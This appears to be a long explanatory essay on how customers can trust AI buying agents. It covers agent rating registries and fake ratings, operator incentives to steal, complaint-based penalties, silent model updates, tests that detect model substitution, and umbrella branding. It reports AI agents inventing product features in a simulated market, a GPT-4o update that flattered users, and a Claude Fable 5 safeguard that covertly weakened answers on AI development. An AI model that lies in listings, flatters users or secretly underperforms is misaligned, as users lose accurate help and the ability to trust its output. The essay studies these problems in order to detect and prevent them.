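Any account can rate an agent in the reputation registry, except accounts belonging to the agent's owner or an authorised operator. The reviewer posts a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality", and can link to a file with evidence, such as a proof of payment. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task with money at stake on the answer.

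The registry has no official score. Someone looking up an agent chooses which reviewers and labels to include and gets the average of the matching ratings. According to the standard, an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate. The standard's designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. As far as the researchers could confirm, the validation registry was not running on any of the three. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

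| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a real interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
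| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A rating counted as having evidence if its linked file contained a proof of payment or named a task the agent had done. Reviewers might have paid agents without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had paid anyone by the method agents commonly use for payments in USDC, a digital dollar, and those reviewers had written 5.1% of the ratings.

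To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced the first money each reviewer's account received and grouped accounts whose money came from the same original source. A shared source can be a sign of fraud but doesn't prove it, since a company that opened accounts for its customers would leave the same trace. But the largest groups also behaved like automated software, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and labels.

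Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Even honest ratings would be hard to average, because the standard sets no scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, more than 700 ratings recorded an agent's revenue, typically about 1,660, and an average that included one of these would not measure the quality of an agent's work.

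### One top score

A small number of fake ratings can also change an agent's score. Suppose reviewers can give at most 100 points and customers trust agents with an average of at least 90. An agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* then needs this many extra scores of 100, rounded up:

n × (90 − m) ÷ (100 − 90)

An agent with three ratings that average 87 needs one more rating, a 100, to raise its average to at least 90. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100, which would cost less than three cents on Base. On all three blockchains, the median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. These figures cover only labels that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, and they were calculated with 100 as the maximum rating.

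The registry puts almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme rating can drastically change any agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero. Using the median would prevent this, because an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to move it that far.

Manipulating ratings was cheap compared with the payments agents received, but those payments were tiny. The median agent on Base had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether false scores had cost anyone money, and there may have been too little trade for ratings to matter much yet.

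They recommend that the registry require proof of a paid interaction and limit the influence of reviewers whose money comes from the same source. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because an operator could pay itself from a second account.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting losses instead of calculating a score. In their system, participants set limits on how much they trust others, and a payment goes ahead only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. If the bakery trusts a trade association up to $500, and the association trusts an agent up to $300, the bakery can pay that agent at most $300 by this route. Creating fake identities doesn't raise the limit, because the association doesn't trust them. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest users' possible losses stayed within the limit.

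After each payment, good or neutral feedback from the buyer restores that trust so the seller can use it again, while bad feedback uses it up. A bakery that overpaid without noticing would restore it every time.

### When a good reputation makes theft pay

An agent that pays suppliers may hold its customers' money, and a good reputation brings it more of that money. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) examine an operator who can either run the agent honestly and collect fees, or take much of the money it is handling, abandon its reputation and start again. A better reputation makes both options more valuable.

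In their model, reputation consists of the agent's score and the amount of evidence behind it, and business increases with both. The comparison is simplest when reputation changes very slowly. Let *v* be the business the agent handles in each period, *f* the share it earns in fees, *θ* the share the operator could steal and *R* the cost of starting again. The two options are then worth:

honest work: fv ÷ (1 − δ)

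theft: θv − R + the value of the new name

The operator steals if the second amount is larger. Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and a theft of 70% in their main calculations. The table applies these to an operator with a δ of 0.9 and an invented restart cost of $500. It ignores the new name's value, which would make theft slightly more attractive. The last two columns add a deposit, equal to 15% of the agent's business, that the operator forfeits if he steals. Tying up that money costs him 3% of the deposit each period.

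| Business per period | Honest work | Theft | Honest work with deposit | Theft with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $200 | $555 | $50 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,775 | $2,250 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 | $5,550 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $13,500 | $11,100 | $10,500 |

Without a deposit, the operator is honest while the agent is little known and steals once it handles more than $5,000. He can take 70 cents of each extra dollar now, while honest fees on that dollar are worth only 60 cents over all future periods. If δ is 0.95, those fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes him less likely to steal. A higher restart cost keeps him honest for longer, but when the fees are worth only 60 cents, enough business will always outweigh it. A deposit that grows with the agent's business doesn't have this weakness.

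However, deposits make honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues show that an honest operator who must put up a larger deposit will choose a lower quality of service. They therefore advise setting deposits no higher than necessary to prevent theft.

They also found that an operator who can keep his agent's old name after a theft is usually more tempted to steal than one who has to start over. A long record keeps attracting customers even after a scandal. In a registry that averages scores, for example, the agent with 1,552 near-perfect ratings could steal from a customer, receive a score of zero and still have an average of 99.8.

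The model has not been tested on data, and its numbers are assumptions. It also assumes that misconduct damages the agent's reputation. That is plausible for theft, because the bakery's owner would notice if $2,100 disappeared and no boxes came. If the agent overpaid by $200, its reputation would survive, and the operator would have no reason to abandon the name.

### A penalty based on complaints

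Most platform operators can't check every transaction, but they do receive complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty that relies on complaints alone, called the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP). In the paper's simulated market, AI agents write product listings and can attract buyers by inventing features, such as waterproofing on a jacket.

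Some misled buyers complain, but so do some satisfied ones. Apart from random variation, the platform sees:

complaint rate = share misled × chance that a misled buyer complains + share satisfied × chance that a satisfied buyer complains

A penalty proportional to this rate would punish honest sellers for false complaints. CARP therefore ignores complaints up to a margin above the usual false rate. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained and the platform forgave complaint rates up to about 7.5%. Above that, a seller's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 (no stars) to 1 (five stars), falls by:

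c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

The constant *c* sets the overall severity. For the same complaint rate, a five-star seller loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with no stars, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely and each of its lies therefore produces fewer complaints. The figure of 3.6 follows from Yang and colleagues' assumption about how much less closely buyers check.

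In tests on four language models, with 30 competing merchants in each market, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP but only 89% to 96% under five other penalty rules. CARP also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with every model. A seller who knew the margin exactly could still lie a little without penalty, but in the basic simulation this harmed only about 2.3% of buyers.

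The penalty alone hardly changed how often the agents lied. They became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, software added a note that their last change to the listing was hurting them and should be reversed. With a persistent version of the note, the share of invented claims among those they added fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. An unrelated note added at the same moments had no such effect.

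Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest, but the agents may partly have been following the advice in the note. A real platform also couldn't count on merchants to give their own agents such a note. Buyers would still have some protection, because agents with a poor reputation sell less.

### Complaints from customers who don't notice

CARP depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones. Someone who buys a "waterproof" jacket finds out whether it is when it rains, but the bakery's owner discovers only one bad deal in twenty. Even if she complained about each one she discovered, an agent that made only bad deals would draw complaints on 5% of its orders. If satisfied customers also complain 5% of the time, a perfect agent would have the same complaint rate, and neither would reach the 7.5% threshold. Yang and colleagues also found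 that CARP failed in simulations once complaints from misled buyers could not be distinguished from noise.

It could work if false complaints were rare. Suppose only 1% of satisfied customers complain, so the platform allows complaint rates up to 1.5%. At the earlier success rates, an agent that bargains properly gets a bad deal 5% of the time, and one that doesn't gets a bad deal 40% of the time. If customers discover one bad deal in twenty, the first agent gets complaints on 1.2% of its deals and the second on 2.6%. A platform would need about 750 deals to tell the two agents apart reliably, which a popular agent would soon reach.

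To set the margin, however, the platform has to know how often satisfied customers complain. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that honest sellers are the largest group. In a market for negotiating agents, the sellers with the fewest complaints could be those whose customers are least likely to notice a bad deal.

*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) describes a scheme meant to get providers to admit failures. After each job, the provider can admit that it went badly and refund the customer. If the provider claims success and the customer disagrees, the system records the complaint against the provider and charges the customer a small fine, since one of them must be lying. Providers then do best to admit failures, as long as customers who contradict them are likely to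 leave. But the scheme assumes that customers can tell good service from bad with certainty. A provider whose agent had skipped the bargaining could claim success every time, and the bakery's owner would have no grounds to disagree.

### Providers that cannot drop their name

Unlike the anonymous operators in these registries, large companies that sell agents under their own names have contracts, bank accounts and offices, so customers can sue them and regulators can fine them. They also can't start over under a new name without losing the customers who know them. If a provider had 100,000 customers like the bakery, each of whose trust was worth $303, changing its name would cost it about $30 million. A company with that much to lose would gain little by cheating on an order of cake boxes, so customers don't need to demand a deposit from it.

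This gives established companies an advantage over honest small developers, who have to pay dues because customers can't tell them from returning cheats. A small developer can reduce the dues by selling through a marketplace that verifies its sellers' identities and doesn't readmit those it has expelled. Gatta and colleagues note that many online platforms already verify identity by asking for business documents or verified payment details.

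A lasting name keeps discovered misconduct linked to the company responsible, even if the company has since replaced the model behind its agent, but the name doesn't help customers discover the misconduct.

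## Model changes that customers are not told about

A provider can replace the model inside the bakery's agent without changing the agent's name, fee or appearance. The owner keeps relying on the agent's good record, which came from the old model, because she doesn't know the model has changed. This is a silent update, meaning an unannounced change by the provider to the model or its settings under the same product name.

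Suppose a provider has a 15% chance of replacing its model in any month. The chance that it still uses the model from a year ago is then 0.85^12, or about 14%. If a bakery owner has twelve months of results, only about 5.7 of those months, on average, describe the current model, and she doesn't know which ones. A model lasts less than seven months on average. A bakery that makes 100 purchases a year would make about 56 in that time, but it needs more than 1,200 to detect a $2.50 difference between two agents.

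### How a service can change under one name

The most obvious change is a new set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launching it in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and kept the name GPT-4o each time.

A provider can also keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the customer's own. For a bargaining agent this may matter as much as a new model, since a single line about patience largely determined how the two sides split the profit in Liang and Xu's experiment. Or the provider can use less computing on each request, for example by shortening the model's reasoning or by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run.

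Some products have no fixed model. The Czech report *Google má problém* (Centrum.cz) cites Google as saying that its Gemini app may choose a model according to how hard the task is, and that paying customers who reach certain limits may continue with a lighter model, Flash-Lite. Such a switch to a weaker model is called a fallback, and providers also use fallbacks when a request touches on a dangerous subject.

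A company that resells access to other companies' models can also bill for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found deceptive claims of this kind among commercial resellers.

### Names that pass to someone else

Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) studies this problem in a market where firms can sell their names without customers seeing the sale. Firms will pay for a good name because customers pay more to whoever holds it. Tadelis showed that good firms can't be the only buyers. If they were, customers would trust every holder of a good name, and a bad firm would profit from buying one just as much as a good one would. In his model, a name is worth something only because the sale is hidden, since customers who saw it would judge the new owner afresh.

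Updating a model without telling customers resembles selling a business name, except that the provider transfers the name to its own new model without being paid for it. The provider also avoids the concessions that customers demand from a seller who starts again under a new name.

Hidden change isn't always bad for customers. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) explains why, using a manager whose ability drifts at random over time. Each result is the sum of the manager's ability, his effort and luck, and employers pay what they expect the next result to be worth. If his ability never changed, they would eventually know it so well that they would put any unusual result down to luck. Extra effort would then earn him nothing, and he would stop making it. Because his ability drifts, employers keep using recent results to judge it, so he still has a reason to work hard.

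The same model fits the bakery if its owner can see how much each deal saved and pays a fee equal to the saving she expects. Let *r* be the variance of the drift between purchases divided by the variance of luck. After a long record, the weight she gives to the latest result is:

K = (√(r² + 4r) − r) ÷ 2

An extra dollar saved today raises her next fee by K dollars, the one after by K(1 − K), and so on. With a discount factor of δ, the total is worth this much to the provider:

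δK ÷ (1 − δ(1 − K))

That is also the most the provider would spend to save her another dollar. The table uses the earlier δ of 0.976 and an assumed standard deviation of $15 per purchase for luck.

| Typical change in the agent's ability between purchases | Most the provider would spend to save the customer another $1 | Typical error in the customer's estimate of the agent's ability |
|---|---|---|
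| None | Nothing | None |
| $0.15 | 29 cents | $1.50 |
| $1.50 | 79 cents | $4.86 |
| $15 | 96 cents | $19.08 |

Changes in an agent's ability give the provider a reason to work, but they also make its record less reliable. When ability typically moves by $1.50 between purchases, the provider tries fairly hard, but the owner's estimate is off by about twice the $2.50 gap she would like to detect. The provider's incentive also depends on the owner seeing the savings. If she sees only one result in twenty, the incentive falls from 79 cents to roughly 40.

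In Holmström's model, a manager's ability changes gradually, whereas a replacement AI model may bargain very differently from its predecessor. George Mailath and Larry Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) fits that case better. In their model, only competent firms can choose to work hard, and a new firm sometimes takes over a name without customers knowing.

Suppose again that deals go well 95% of the time with effort and 60% without it, and that customers learn of every failure. If the same firm always holds the name, customers eventually grow so sure of it that it can slacken with little harm to its reputation, as in Cripps and colleagues' argument. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance between purchases that a new firm takes over, and that the new firm is as likely to be inept as competent. Customers' confidence that the firm is competent never rises above about 97%, and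 a failure cuts it to 81%, which gives a competent firm a good reason to avoid failures. If the chance of a takeover is 90%, confidence never rises above 51%, and a failure cuts it only to 46%. The firm then has little reason to work, because hardly anything it does affects how customers see the name.

Mailath and Samuelson also asked who buys names when their holders leave. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average name, which they can improve. Inept firms do better with a very good one, because they can profit from it while it declines.

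### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes that made their products worse. Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) about bugs in the servers that run its Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) about changes to Claude Code, its programming agent. The table also includes a case from June 2026, which Goldman (2026) described in the Fortune article *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*.

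| What changed | Start | What brought it to light | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made GPT-4o flatter its users | 24 April 2025 | User feedback and internal signals, within three days | 4 days to start the rollback |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | User complaints, from early August | 30 days to a fix |
| Claude sometimes wrote stray foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | Anthropic's investigation of the complaints | 8 days to a fix |
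| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | User complaints, soon afterwards | 34 days to reverse it |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User complaints | 15 days to a fix |
| A new instruction limited the length of Claude Code's text | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests by Anthropic | 4 days to reverse it |
| Claude Fable 5 weakened some answers on AI development | 9 June 2026 | People reading its safety document, within hours | About 2 days to promise a change |

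In most of these cases the company's own tests had missed the problem. OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. One likely cause of the problem was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore probably contributed to the problem, and it also helped the update pass the final checks.

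Anthropic's server bugs took longer to find because they affected few requests at first. The routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the start and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems.

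The same bug shows that the service customers get under one model name can depend on the platform they use. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud platform, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than one in 250,000.

The Claude Code problems had three separate causes, each affecting different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Only the reduction in reasoning deliberately traded quality for speed, and Anthropic had explained it to users in a message inside the product. The limit on text length, a line in the system prompt, had passed weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed that this line had lowered performance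 by 3%. Anthropic credited users who sent in reports or posted examples that others could reproduce.

Fable 5 is the only case in the table in which the company meant to hide the change from the people it affected. When the model detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the practice, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and that paragraph set off the protests. Users would have found it hard to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary poor one.

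Nobody knows how many silent changes were never found. Those that were found mostly affected conversation and programming, where users can see a strange character, a forgetful assistant or code that doesn't run. If an update made an agent accept box suppliers' second offers instead of their fourth, the bakery's owner would see a closed deal and polite messages, with no obvious sign that anything had changed.

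### Complaints about models that hadn't changed

Users also complain about models that have not changed, so their complaints are an unreliable sign of a change. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, according to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Newcomers were also 11.6 points more critical on their first vote than newcomers a year earlier. People apparently raised their standards as they got used to better AI elsewhere.

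This makes it hard to interpret a poll by the technology site Android Authority in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters chose to take part. Some suspected Google of using less computing power for each answer, but Centrum.cz notes that they offered no evidence. The voters may have noticed a real change, or Gemini may have stayed the same while their expectations rose.

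### Tests of which model is answering

A customer who suspects that a seller has switched models can compare the answers she gets with answers from the model she paid for. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of testing whether both sets of answers could come from the same probability distribution and found that each had a weakness.

Customers can't reliably identify a model by asking its name, because the seller can instruct it to give another one. In earlier work, text classifiers, which learn to recognise a model's style, told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used them to tell models from their quantized copies, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better for large models when all the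 answers came from the quantized copy. When only a fifth did, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is more sensitive, but many sellers don't reveal these probabilities, and the customer needs her own copy of the model. Cai and colleagues also tested trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can prove which software is running. These slowed the service by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one, but only the seller can install them.

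The newest test needs only the text of the answers. Honest sellers choose different settings for the same model, such as how much randomness to allow, and a naive test would mistake these differences for a switch. API-TAIL therefore works in three steps:

1. It feeds each answer into the customer's own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising the words are. The score is the total surprise minus the surprise expected from that model, divided by the standard deviation.
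2. It adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. An honest seller's unusual settings shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest seller's settings could plausibly produce, it flags the seller. For a batch of 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8.

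Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers from sellers of two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and from six possible substitutes. The test's false-alarm rate was below 0.5% for most of the 26 sellers they had classed as honest, and the highest rate was 6.9%. They then simulated cheating by mixing in substitutes' answers. The table shows how often the test caught a simulated seller of Qwen3.8-27B that used another model for 10% of a batch of 200 requests.

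| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller related model, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Across both claimed models, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations. It required under 16 cents of requests and a few minutes on one graphics chip. But when the answers were long, it almost always missed the previous version from the developer's platform, catching it only 7% of the time even when that version wrote a quarter of 400 answers.

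The chance that a flagged seller is cheating depends on how common cheating is and how often the test flags honest sellers. Suppose one seller in twenty replaces 10% of its answers, and the test catches such a seller 69% of the time. If the test also flags 6.9% of honest sellers, only about a third of flagged sellers are cheating. With a false alarm rate of 0.2%, which is closer to what most of the sellers showed, about 95% of flagged sellers are cheating.

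API-TAIL needs the weights of the model a provider claims to serve, so outsiders can't use it to check GPT-6 Astra or Claude, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. It is useful for checking resellers of open models, because customers or a watchdog can download the original.

These tests also detect only whether a model changed, not whether it bargains worse. One of the lowest-ranked models in Liang and Xu's negotiations did almost as well as the strongest, so a substitute might cost the bakery nothing. But a provider could keep the same model and cut an agent's bargaining from ten rounds to three, and every message would pass the test.

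### Fixed versions, notices and quiet fixes

Developers who buy access to a model directly can often pin a version by requesting a dated release that the provider doesn't update. A company that builds a purchasing agent on a pinned version can expect its test results to hold for longer. In spring 2026, a developer using Anthropic's models directly would have avoided all three Claude Code problems, because they were in the product around the model. Pinning wouldn't have helped in August 2025, when the servers were at fault and Sonnet 4's weights hadn't changed.

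Pinning also has drawbacks for a bargaining agent. A supplier who finds a phrase that makes the agent give in can keep using it until the customer moves to another version. The customer also misses improvements, and she will have to switch eventually because providers retire old models. The bakery's owner rarely has this choice, since she subscribes to a finished product and the provider chooses its model.

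A notice would help her more. If she knew that the provider replaced the model on 1 June, she could set aside older reviews and start a fresh comparison from that date. Even the provider can struggle to trace complaints to a change. Anthropic saw negative reports jump on 29 August 2025 and didn't at first connect them with a routine change it had made to its servers that day. OpenAI hadn't announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to list their known limitations.

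However, customers don't always act on notices. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it added reminders at startup and a visible control, but most users kept the lower setting. If providers announced every small adjustment, the important notices would be easy to miss.

Providers also have a reason to make some changes quietly. If a provider learns that a certain phrase makes its agent reveal the bakery's $2,500 ceiling, announcing the fault before repairing it would tell every supplier what to write. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic made a related argument about Fable 5. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build than a hidden one, which can be narrower. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice to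 hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Secrecy is easiest to justify during the few days a provider needs to fix a fault that suppliers could exploit. After the fix, the provider can publish the date and kind of change without giving suppliers anything to exploit. Secrecy is much harder to justify when a change saves the provider money at the customer's expense, because keeping it secret harms only the customer.

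Customers can plan for a fallback or complain about it only if they know it happens. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names subjects, such as virology and toxicology, on which the model still hands requests to Opus 5, so a biologist knows not to rely on Fable's general reputation there. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of such interventions. With the models it released that day, Anthropic cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%. It had said in June that it would relax the safeguards over time, so the complaints may not have caused the cut.

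## One brand name over many AI products

A provider usually sells several products under one name, which economists call an umbrella brand. The bakery's owner might use one company's chat assistant to draft emails, its coding tool to maintain her online shop and its buying agent to order boxes. She can judge the emails and the code herself, so she may wonder whether good code is a reason to trust the buying agent.

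Buyers of ordinary goods often judge a product by others of the same brand. *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) reviews the evidence, including Tülin Erdem's finding that shoppers expect toothpaste and toothbrushes of the same brand to be of similar quality. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2016) cites a study of a grocery company that put its name on a new product, which failed. Shoppers who already bought the original product then bought less of it. Judging products by their shared brand makes sense if their qualities are related, or if the shared name gives the company more to lose from selling a bad product.

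### Which companies share a name

Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, compares an established reputation to a bond. A company that puts its old name on a new product risks the old product's sales, because customers who find the new one bad may conclude that both are. The name can therefore be a credible sign that both are good. But the model assumes that sharing a name costs more than creating a new one, and Wernerfelt (2012), in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, admits he never liked that assumption. He suggests it may still hold if companies count indirect costs, such as the risk to the old product.

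Cabral's *Stretching Firm and Brand Reputation* (2000) assumes that all of a company's products have the same quality, which only the company knows. Its example is Canon, which made cameras before it made photocopiers. People who liked the cameras would pay more for a Canon photocopier, and a bad photocopier would lower their opinion of the cameras. Better companies worry less about this risk because they expect their new products to work. Among companies with equal reputations, those that put their existing name on a new product are therefore the better ones. A company with a good name may still keep it off a new product that would earn little, to protect the name.

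In *Linking Reputations*, Miklós-Thal (2008) lets quality differ between a company's products and finds that a shared name can credibly show that two products are alike, but cannot guarantee that they are good. A company with one good and one bad product may avoid sharing a name because the bad product would hurt the good one's reputation. A company with two bad products may share one, because customers will soon learn that both are bad anyway.

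The value of a shared brand name as a sign of quality depends on customers noticing bad products. If a provider has an excellent coding tool and a poor buying agent, and nobody can tell that the agent is poor, the agent doesn't endanger the coding tool's reputation. The provider can use one name for both, so customers can learn little about the agent from the name.

### Two products behind one threat

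A shared name can also change how a provider behaves. Cabral's 2007 paper, which gives the condition that keeps a one-product provider honest, also covers a company with two products. If customers see quality perfectly, sharing a name doesn't change that condition, because cheating on both products saves twice as much as cheating on one and loses twice as much future profit.

Sharing a name does matter when good products sometimes fail through bad luck. Suppose the provider sells the bakery two products, each with the figures used earlier. The fee is $10, skipping the work saves $2, and the product succeeds 95% of the time with effort and 60% without it. If the products have separate names, a provider that skips the work on both has a 40% chance of losing the customer's trust in each. If they share a name, customers might stop trusting both after any failure. The provider then has only a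 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of keeping their trust, because both products must succeed. The chance of punishment rises from 1 − β, or 0.40, to 1 − β², or 0.64.

This strict rule also raises an honest provider's chance of losing trust through bad luck from 5% to 9.75%. Customers could use a more lenient rule and leave only if both products fail in the same period. An honest provider would then lose them only 0.25% of the time, but one that cheated on a single product would keep them 98% of the time.

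The table gives the lowest discount factor δ that keeps the provider honest under each arrangement. In the last column, customers discover only one failure in a hundred for either product.

| Names and rule | Honest provider loses trust | Provider that cheats on both loses trust | Least δ, all failures discovered | Least δ, one in 100 discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate names | 5% for each product | 40% for each product | 0.43 | 0.987 |
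| Shared name, any failure ends trust in both | 9.75% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.974 |
| Shared name, only a double failure ends trust | 0.25% | 16% | 0.88 | Above 0.9999 |

The first three columns assume that customers discover every failure. In that case, no arrangement keeps a provider honest if its δ is below 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.43, only a shared name with the strict rule works. Between 0.43 and 0.88, separate names are more profitable because one unlucky failure doesn't cost the provider both products. Above 0.88, a shared name with the lenient rule is best for the provider. At a δ of 0.9, for example, the bakery's trust in the two products is worth about $156 under the lenient rule, $110 under separate names and $85 under the strict rule. The boundaries shift to 0.21, 0.28 and 0.65 if good products succeed 90% of the time and effort costs a tenth of the fee.

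The lenient rule becomes useless when customers rarely discover failures, because they almost never find two at once. The strict rule still helps. If customers discovered only one failure in a hundred, a provider with a δ of 0.976 would cheat under separate names but stay honest under a shared one. In the published version, *Umbrella branding with imperfect observability and moral hazard*, Cabral (2009) points out the drawback that one bad signal may end two streams of revenue.

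### When the shared name makes a difference

Hakenes and Peitz reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model. A company chooses the quality of each product once and sells it for two periods. If a product is bad, customers find out after the first period with probability *d*. Good products never fail. Let *v* be what customers pay per period for a good product and *c* the total extra cost of making it good. A company that sells the products under separate names makes them good if:

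c ≤ dv

Under a shared name, where one bad product destroys trust in both, the condition is:

c ≤ d(2 − d)v

With a $10 fee and a cost of $2 for each of two purchases, *c* is $4. The company then makes good products under separate names only if the detection rate is at least 40%, but under a shared name a rate of about 23% is enough. The shared name therefore matters only when the rate is between these two figures.

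The bakery's coding tool and buying agent are much less alike than the products in this example. Suppose customers always detect bad code. If the two products bring in equal fees, the shared name halves the detection rate the buying agent needs, from 40% to 20%. If customers detect a bad buying agent 5% of the time, the coding tool would have to bring in at least $70 for every $10 from the agent. Hakenes and Peitz conclude that a shared name can't assure customers of the quality of both a product whose quality they almost never learn and one whose quality they soon learn, because they expect the company to make only the second one well.

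In their model, a company may even sell a good product at a loss to support its brand name. In one example, a product costs $5 to make well but brings in only $4. The company still makes it well because the shared name leads customers to trust a second product, which earns a profit of $15. An AI provider could have the same reason to run a good chat assistant that loses money.

### Profit that serves as a hostage

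According to Rasmusen, a company can stretch its reputation to a second product only if it has monopoly power in the first. His argument starts from Klein and Leffler's premium, the extra profit that a company would lose by cheating. In a competitive market, rivals push the price down until the premium is just large enough to keep a company honest about that one product, which leaves no profit to guarantee a second. If the company raised its price to create some, a rival would take its customers. A monopolist already charges more than it needs to stay honest, so it can use the extra profit to guarantee a second product.

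Suppose the bakery discovers one bad box deal in a hundred, and the provider has a δ of 0.976. If the provider sold the bakery only the buying agent, it would take a fee of about $16 to keep the provider honest. Now suppose the provider also earns $8 from the bakery each quarter on the coding tool, which never fails if the provider does its work, and that the bakery would drop both products after discovering one bad box deal. The provider then risks losing the coding tool's profit too, so an agent fee of about $8 is enough to keep it honest. A bakery that values the agent's help at $12 per purchase can now trust the agent, which it couldn't do before.

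If several companies offered equally good coding tools, competition would reduce the $8 to about five cents, and the shared name would lower the agent's fee by about that much. A company that sells only buying agents would struggle against a provider with a coding monopoly, because it would have to charge about $16 to be as trustworthy, even if its agent were just as good. Rasmusen shows that customers can still benefit from this kind of leverage, especially if two monopolists compete for the second market.

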